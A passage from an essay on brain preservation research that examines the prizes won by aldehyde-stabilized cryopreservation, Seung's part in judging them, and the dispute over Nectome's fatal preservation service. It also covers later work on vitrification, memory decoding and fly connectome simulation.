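Sampling leaves much of a brain unexamined. If a tenth of the pig's brain had been ruined, four random samples would all have missed the damage about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Two hundred samples, as for the rabbit, would almost certainly have included some of it. Hayworth's other scans and his inspection of the slices make such extensive damage in the pig unlikely, but they could not rule out a small region with broken connections.

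The images also could not show how the tissue would look after a century, since the winning rabbit brain spent one night in storage. The case for long storage rests on the near absence of chemical reactions at −135 °C and on a test in which Song and Fahy, according to Hayworth, cycled the temperature of preserved tissue. This argument is reasonable, and the prize rules required no further evidence.

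The evaluation could not test brain function, because glutaraldehyde had killed the animals. Hayworth told Ford that "the only thing that we were testing was the connectome". He expected most of the relevant molecules to survive too, and put the chance that ASC preserves enough for a future revival at 99%. He based that figure on his judgement of the neuroscience literature, and the prize evaluation could not have established it. McKenzie and colleagues agree that fixation should keep most large molecules in place, but note that it can change the shape of proteins and that perfusion probably disturbs the distribution of small molecules. They add that nobody can yet reliably decode memories from a static brain.

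Song proposed a more direct test of memory. A researcher would train five mice to fear something, leave five untrained, preserve all ten brains and ask someone else to sort them into the two groups using only the preserved tissue. Consistent success would show that a trace of the training had survived, even if nobody could read the memory itself. This would be a modest version of the sonata experiment that Seung described in 2010. Neither evaluation included such a test.

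Song also began perfusing the animals while they were still alive, so their brains did not go without circulation before the fixative arrived. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026), in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, accept that perfusion at the time of death can distribute cryoprotectant quickly in ideal laboratory conditions. They consider it unreliable in donated human brains because of the dying process, the delay after death and disease in the blood vessels. The large-mammal prize, as quoted in Scientific American, was for a method that a hospital or hospice could adopt "immediately upon clinical death". Song has since written that ASC has to begin before death. If she is right, the method still needed changes before a hospital could use it after clinical death, even though the pig brain met the prize's standard for tissue.

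### Seung's part in the decisions

Seung was one of two judges of the rabbit brain. Prisco (2016), in *The Small Mammal Brain Preservation Prize Has Been Won*, and Cerullo (2016), in *Small Mammalian Brain Prize Winner!*, both name him and Hayworth, as did Song in her talk. The Foundation's announcement mentions a panel but names only Hayworth.

Seung's part in the pig decision is less certain. Song writes that he and Hayworth reviewed the three-dimensional images together, traced neurons through them and agreed that she had won. But she treats the two prizes as a single event, so she may mean only the rabbit. Her account is also imprecise elsewhere, giving Seung's book the title of his TED talk. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation credited a "judging committee" without naming its members. Seung probably judged the pig brain as well, since the Foundation listed only two judges, but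 neither its announcement nor its evaluation page confirms this.

No public comment by Seung on either result has come to light. The enthusiastic quotations in the announcements are Hayworth's. By agreeing that an entry met the rules, Seung would have accepted that the wiring in the samples was traceable, but not necessarily that the animals' memories had survived or that anyone should use the method on people. Other people connected with the Foundation also treated these as separate questions. Peter, an unpaid adviser, called the pig result "a remarkable achievement" but doubted that the research would ever enable the person whose brain was preserved to survive. Shermer, who had watched the rabbit procedure, also doubted that uploading a connectome would be the same as waking up.

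### Hendricks and Hayworth on what a connectome contains

Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist at McGill University who studies the worm *C. elegans*, attacked the whole idea in MIT Technology Review in 2015, before the first award. *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article* quotes him at length. Hendricks pointed out that nobody could yet simulate even the worm from its wiring diagram. He argued that we can tell from a synapse on a map that two neurons may influence each other, but we can tell little about how. He also argued that even a successful simulation would be a new person with a separate consciousness. Hendricks called reanimation "an abjectly false hope" and wrote that those who profit from it deserve "anger and contempt".

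Hayworth replied that the worm is hard to simulate because researchers do not know enough about how its types of neuron and synapse behave. They could learn this from experiments on other worms and then apply it to the wiring of a particular one. He gave the retina as an example of a circuit that scientists understand well enough to simulate. He also compared the brain to an artificial neural network, which someone can copy by reading off its connection strengths, even imprecisely. Electron micrographs give information about the strength of a synapse as well as its existence. He thought the worry about the new person made no more sense than asking whether the data on a new laptop are really the old data.

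In the comments under the reply, Hendricks said that the two of them agreed about most things. He did not object to research on preserving tissue, but he opposed selling a service based on technology that did not exist, which he compared to selling tickets to Mars. But he did not accept that learning must change the wiring. When worms learn to avoid a taste, he wrote, a particular form of the insulin receptor moves to a set of synapses. He recalled no evidence that the shape of the cells or their connections changed, although nobody had checked with an electron microscope.

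Song joined the discussion and suggested that the two men meant different things by "connectome". Hendricks meant a diagram of which neurons connect to which, while Hayworth meant everything that a well-informed scientist could infer from detailed micrographs, including each neuron's type and the chemicals it uses. This explains part of the disagreement, but the receptor example is still an objection, because even Hayworth's broader connectome would not include a change that isn't visible in micrographs. ASC would probably still hold the receptor in place, so the example is a better objection to the prize's test than to the method that won the prize.

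Hayworth and Hendricks held similar views on commercial services. Hayworth agreed that nobody should pay $80,000 to have a brain frozen without rigorous evidence that at least the connectome survives. He wanted only regulated doctors to perform such procedures. He also wanted the law to let terminally ill patients choose preservation before their hearts stopped, a much larger change than Hendricks wanted to defend.

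### Whether to offer it to patients

After the rabbit award, people asked Hayworth whether cryonics organisations should start using ASC at once. In *The prize win is a vindication of the idea of cryonics*, he said his personal opinion was "a steadfast NO". The evidence was a single paper on healthy laboratory animals, and he did not trust organisations that had sold an unproven procedure for years to carry out a new one properly on people who were dying or already dead.

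Hayworth said other laboratories should first replicate the result. A medical team would then develop a surgical procedure and test it on animals in conditions like those of terminal illness or recent death. A hospital would begin trials on people only after that, and would use dye to check that fluid had reached the whole brain and biopsies to check the tissue. He argued that skipping these steps would set back scientific acceptance and lead to more deaths in the end.

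A reader objected that clinical trials measure safety and efficacy, that the procedure kills the patient, and that nobody can measure efficacy without revival. Hayworth's plan does measure tissue quality instead of the outcome patients care about. This would at least expose a badly performed procedure, but it could not show whether a well-performed one would ever work. Another commenter, an adviser to the Foundation whose friend had died a few hours earlier, accepted Hayworth's caution as a scientist but thought that people with nothing to lose should have the best available option.

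When the Foundation announced the pig award in 2018, it said it did not support offering ASC "or any other preservation method" to human patients, because one laboratory demonstration could not answer the questions about quality control that any human procedure raises. In the same announcement, it said the result "clears the way" to developing ASC into a last-resort medical option. Wiley, in *Implications of the BPF large mammal brain preservation prize*, described the Foundation as supporting further research and a standard medical practice unless someone could show why others should not have the choice.

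In the paper that accompanied the award in February 2018, Hayworth called for hospitals eventually to offer ASC as a form of euthanasia. He illustrated the proposal with a story about a man with Alzheimer's disease who chooses the procedure in 2030 and undergoes it in 2032. In the story, an outside organisation checks biopsies of the brain before the insurer pays. Song had founded a company, Nectome, in January 2016 to develop the method for human brains.

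## Preservation research and Seung's statements since 2018

The press reported Nectome's plans in March 2018, in the same week as the pig award. The company proposed to connect terminally ill patients to life support, anaesthetise them and pump preservative through their carotid arteries while they were still alive. Its founders called the process "100% fatal". According to Fortune (2018), Nectome already had 25 paying customers. One was Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who assumed his brain would be "uploaded to the cloud". The Foundation had just said it did not support offering ASC to patients.

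### The dispute over Nectome

The neuroscientists whom reporters interviewed were scornful. Fortune's story repeated the phrase "abjectly false hope", which Hendricks had used in 2015, before ASC had won a prize. Attention then turned to Ed Boyden, an MIT neuroscientist whose lab had a subcontract under a federal grant to Nectome. The company had received more than $915,000 from the National Institute of Mental Health, according to Live Science's *MIT Just Cut Ties with Nectome, the '100-Percent-Fatal' Brain-Preserving Company*. The MIT Media Lab explained that Boyden's group aimed to see the circuits of mouse brains more clearly by combining Nectome's chemistry with expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that a light microscope can show finer detail.

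MIT ended the subcontract at the beginning of April after reviewing the "scientific premises" of Nectome's commercial plans and some of the company's public statements, according to Fortune's *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the '100% Fatal' Brain Freeze Startup* (2018). MIT added that neuroscientists did not know whether any method preserves all the biomolecules related to memory and the mind, or whether anyone could ever re-create a person's consciousness. Eagleman had raised much the same doubt about Seung's hypothesis in 2012. This doubt is no reason to think the pig's wiring was untraceable, and MIT still thought the chemistry might be useful for brain banks and drug research. But Nectome could not show more than traceable wiring, and a company that takes money for a fatal procedure needs to.

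Song, whom the press still knew as Robert McIntyre, told Live Science that "we" had never given embalming fluid to a living animal or human and did not plan to. She can only have meant Nectome, because she had perfused a live rabbit in front of Hayworth and Shermer in 2015, while working for 21st Century Medicine. Nectome removed references to "backing up" minds from its website. When STAT later asked Boyden about the company's research for *After ghoulish allegations, a brain-preservation company seeks redemption*, he declined to comment.

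### Preserving a pig's brain after death

Song's original version of ASC has to begin before death, which no end-of-life law permits. In Oregon, where Nectome plans to operate, a terminally ill person may take lethal medication prescribed by a doctor, but nobody may start surgery until a clinician declares death. By then the heart has stopped, and the brain's small blood vessels soon begin to swell and clot, which keeps the fixative out. Harms (2026) describes in *Nectome* how Song spent years speeding up the surgery. In 2021 she and two assistants needed 22 minutes for a pig, and they now need about five. Harms visited the company in March 2026 and bought two discounts on its service, so he has a stake in its success.

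Song and her colleagues published the results as a preprint in 2026. In the abstract, reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, they report "connectomically traceable whole brains", provided that the blood washout starts within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest. According to a New Scientist article reposted by Clark (2026) in *Huge leap for brain preservation*, the team put a tube into a pig's heart about ten minutes after it stopped, flushed out the blood, and pumped in aldehydes and then cryoprotectant. They cooled the brain to about −32 °C and later examined samples from its outer layer. The cells were clearly damaged when perfusion began about 18 minutes after death, but the neurons and synapses looked excellent when it began just under 14 minutes after death. The team could also follow neurons' branches through three-dimensional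 images, according to Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026), which credits one of the pictures to Hayworth and his laboratory campus.

The 14-minute limit rests on very few animals. A reader who commented on Song's *Less Dead* (2026), the essay in which she announced the service, counted five pigs in the preprint. According to the reader, the first two attempts failed because of a misplaced tube and the next three succeeded, the last after a 14-minute delay. If the reader is right, the evidence that 14 minutes is short enough comes from one pig, and the failures may have had little to do with delay. Song tells customers that the limit is 12 minutes, a figure from her work on rats. Other researchers have perfused brains at least partly after 30 or even 60 minutes, often using cooling or drugs that constrict blood vessels. Their results vary so much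 that nobody has established a sharp cut-off.

People may also die more slowly than the pigs did. Song's figure of twelve minutes is based on a quick death in which breathing fails. Harms expects a patient to die about 50 minutes after the drink, but says it can take hours. The brain may be short of oxygen for part of that time, and he calls the possible damage a somewhat open question.

An outsider has checked Nectome's work once. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, watched Song preserve a rat whose heart had stopped five minutes earlier. She kept one half of its brain at −32 °C and put the other in an oven at 60 °C for 12 hours. Critch chose slices from both halves at random, so that Song could not pick her best tissue. He had a laboratory in Berkeley image them and consulted several neuroscientists. He concluded that both halves were traceable and equally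 well preserved, and recommended investing $550,000. The images Song has published from this test show single slices, not the three-dimensional tracing that Seung wanted.

Song prefers storage at −32 °C because it is about ten times cheaper than storage at −122 °C and a freezer breakdown does less harm. At −32 °C the cryoprotectant stays liquid and chemical reactions continue, whereas the original ASC brains were solid glass at −135 °C. The team expects the brain to stay stable for thousands of years, and Future Timeline gives their projection as a loss of about 0.1% of key molecular structures in 6,000 years.

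The projection goes far beyond the oven test, as a rough calculation shows. In Asterisk, Song and her colleague Charlie Dever use the rule that cooling by 10 °C halves the rate of a chemical reaction. By this rule, reactions are about 37 times slower at −32 °C than in a room at 20 °C (2^5.2 ≈ 37), and about 46,000 times slower at −135 °C. A century in Nectome's storage at −32 °C would equal 2.7 years at room temperature, and twelve hours in the oven would equal only about ten months in storage. Some reactions slow down more than the rule predicts, so the projection may be right, but it depends on the chemistry of fixed tissue, and nobody has observed anything close to it.

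Nobody has yet shown that Nectome's method keeps the wiring of a human brain traceable. The best human result Song has described came from a 46-year-old man who had an assisted death and donated his body. She began perfusing it 90 minutes after he died. Some regions received no fixative, and Hayworth did not think anyone could trace the wiring in images he saw from a region that had received it. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (2026) describes another case, in which doctors removed a woman's brain 20 hours after an assisted death and soaked it in fixative. Synapses and their vesicles were still visible, but the tissue around them was full of small holes.

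### Selling preservation before anyone has replicated it

Nectome set its initial price at $250,000. In spring 2026, when it had not yet preserved a customer, it also sold advance purchases for $100,000 and discount cards for $20,000. Song wrote in *Less Dead* that the company had evidence that it preserves "all the information that would be needed for revival". The pig images are evidence about structure, so this claim also depends on an unconfirmed theory of memory.

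João Pedro de Magalhães of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that the method fixes the brain with toxic chemicals, with no expectation that it will be biologically viable. He also doubted that anyone could live on through a reconstructed connectome, since even a perfect copy of his mind would be "a different entity". Brian Wowk was more positive, though he has an interest in the method because his company, 21st Century Medicine, helped to develop ASC. He said the work showed that the line between life and death is more complicated than the loss of vital functions.

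The most useful criticism came from a research scientist at Sparks Brain Preservation, a rival organisation, who commented on Harms's report. The scientist said that no organisation, including Sparks, had yet met the standards Hayworth set in 2018 for offering the procedure to people. Nectome now has a published protocol and results from a few pigs, but it lacks the replication by other laboratories that Hayworth also wanted. Song has asked Hayworth to help certify her company's work. He has the expertise, but a laboratory with no connection to the prize would be a better check.

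### Vitrification without fixation

Fahy had gone back to trying to vitrify brains without fixing them first, a problem that ASC avoids. He and his colleagues describe their results in *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification*. They used M22, a cryoprotectant that 21st Century Medicine developed and Alcor has used since 2005. Their vitrified rabbit brains had no visible ice damage but shrank severely, like 21st Century Medicine's earlier ones.

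The new part of the work is an attempt to reverse the shrinkage. The team perfused other rabbit brains with M22, apparently without vitrifying them, then washed some of it out before fixing the tissue. At a concentration of 5 moles per litre, the brains were still quite shrunken. At 3 moles, they had expanded again, and synapses with vesicles were recognisable. At 1 mole, some neurons had burst, which Fahy's team blames on how the cryoprotectant was removed. They say they have since solved this problem but have not published the data. A supporter of aldehyde fixation reviewed the paper in detail in *Honey, I shrunk the brain*. Even in the better images, he could not always tell one large branch from two smaller ones.

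The paper also reports on human tissue. Stephen Coles, a researcher on ageing who died of cancer in 2014, had agreed to let Fahy study samples of his brain. The Alcor Podcast describes the project as a collaboration with Alcor. Coles's brain had been short of oxygen for two days before he died, and perfusion began three hours after death. The samples then spent four years in liquid nitrogen. Under the electron microscope, the cells and synapses looked dehydrated but mostly intact. Partial rehydration restored the neurons' normal shapes, but the team examined the rehydrated samples only with a light microscope, which cannot show whether the finest branches are whole. Fahy believes that Coles's brain could one day be revived, while other experts are less optimistic, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026).

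This is better evidence than Hayworth had when he rejected the company's vitrified rabbit samples. Fahy has now shown that part of the shrinkage is reversible and that synapses are present in the shrunken tissue. But nobody has traced the wiring through a brain vitrified without fixative. Showing that the tissue is "mostly intact" wouldn't settle the question either, because a few clusters of ambiguous breaks could scramble a circuit. Conventional cryonics therefore still hasn't passed Hayworth's test, though it looks less hopeless than it did in 2015.

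Untraceable tissue may also not be lost. One contributor to the discussion of *Less Dead* argued that tracing neurons under today's microscopes can show that a brain is well preserved, but failing to trace them doesn't prove that it is badly preserved. Neurons differ in their mix of molecules, so a future investigator might match the two ends of a broken axon by their chemistry. If ten severed axons look alike but each has its own chemical signature, there is only one sensible way to rejoin them. This works only if the signatures are distinct and survive the damage, and nobody has shown either for a badly preserved brain.

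Song suggested an experiment to measure how often tracers make mistakes, which would be better than asking an expert whether an image looks traceable. Some laboratory mice have a fluorescent protein in a scattering of their neurons, which makes the complete shape of each of those neurons visible. A researcher could preserve such brains after different delays, hide the fluorescent signal, trace the neurons without it and compare the tracings with the true shapes. Song has not done the experiment and says it is harder than it sounds.

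### Does memory lie in the wiring?

All this research concerns the second part of Seung's test. For the first part, whether we are our connectomes, the Brain Preservation Foundation created the Aspirational Neuroscience Prize. It offers $100,000 to the first team that decodes a non-trivial memory from a static map of synaptic connections. The team would have to use the map to work out something an animal had learned, without watching the animal's neurons fire. This is close to Seung's sonata experiment. Success would be far better evidence for his hypothesis than any image of well-preserved tissue, but no one is known to have done it.

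Neuroscientists disagree about whether memories could be extracted from the structure of a preserved brain. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, who co-wrote the 2024 review of structural preservation, and two colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists for a paper published in 2025. About 70% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through patterns of connection and synaptic strengths, but respondents did not agree on which physical features matter. Their median estimate of the chance of extracting any long-term memories from a static snapshot of brain structure was about 40%.

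That figure is much lower than Hayworth's 99% for ASC, and it concerns "any" memories rather than a whole person. It is still too high to call the idea absurd. The statement that 70% agreed with included synaptic strength, so they did not endorse a bare diagram of which neuron connects to which. The survey records opinion in a field that has never decoded such a memory, but it does undercut the Foundation's 2010 claim of an "overwhelming consensus" that a person's essence lies in the wiring.

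### The simulated fly and Seung's statements

By this time Seung had helped produce a much larger connectome than the worm's. In October 2024 he and hundreds of other scientists published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. They worked from images of 7,050 slices of a single brain, and Seung's group helped write the software that joined the cross-sections into cells. Experts and volunteers then corrected the software's mistakes.

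Philip Shiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used the map to build a simulation. Each simulated neuron is a simple unit that adds up incoming signals, gradually loses charge and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Zimmer (2024) reported in the New York Times that when the researchers activated the neurons that detect sugar, the model produced the command to stick out the proboscis, the fly's tubular mouthpart. When they activated only the sugar-detecting neurons on the right, it produced commands to bend the proboscis to the right, as a real fly would.

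Seung told Zimmer that the simulations reminded him of the old speculation about moving our minds into computers. Mind uploading had been science fiction, he said, but now "mind uploading — for a fly, at least — is becoming mainstream science". A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Flies stick out their proboscis at sugar without having to learn it, so the simulation did not recover any of this particular fly's memories. It also did not reproduce everything the fly could do. But it does show that a wiring diagram with very simple model neurons can predict some behaviour, which partly answers the critics who pointed to the worm.

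Other models support the same limited conclusion. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Seung welcomed "an entirely new field, which is connectome-based brain simulation". One of its early results was a model of the optic lobe, the part of the fly's brain that processes vision. The model accurately predicted which neurons respond to different visual stimuli. Seung also gave Princeton Engineering a more traditional reason for the work, saying that any brain we truly understand "tells us something about all brains".

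A later demonstration of a fly "upload" caused some confusion. Shiu joined Eon, a company that Song helped found and still advises, and Eon connected a version of Shiu's brain model to a simulated body. Song calls the result a "partial upload". Seung's remark to Zimmer was about Shiu's original simulation, not Eon's. A critic in the *Less Dead* discussion objected that a separate program controlled the simulated fly's movements and can make it walk without any brain model. If so, the walking isn't evidence that the connectome was enough. The neuroscientist Karl Friston doubts that anyone will ever fully simulate a human connectome, because experience constantly reshapes its synapses, according to Gizmodo's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading*.

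Seung has become more interested in simulation since 2012, when he was sceptical of it. In December 2025, *Connectome Pioneer Sebastian Seung Is Building A Digital Brain* (Vance, 2025) introduced Seung's company, Memazing. The article opens with a salon on "synthesizing consciousness through neuroscience" at a Stanford professor's home.

None of these statements is about preserving people. Song recommends Seung's TED talk to readers of *Less Dead* who want to know what "connectomically traceable" means, but that is her use of his work. Seung did not mention Nectome in his remarks about the fly, and it is unclear whether he has commented on the company elsewhere. In June 2026 the Brain Preservation Foundation's website still listed him as an adviser and a judge.
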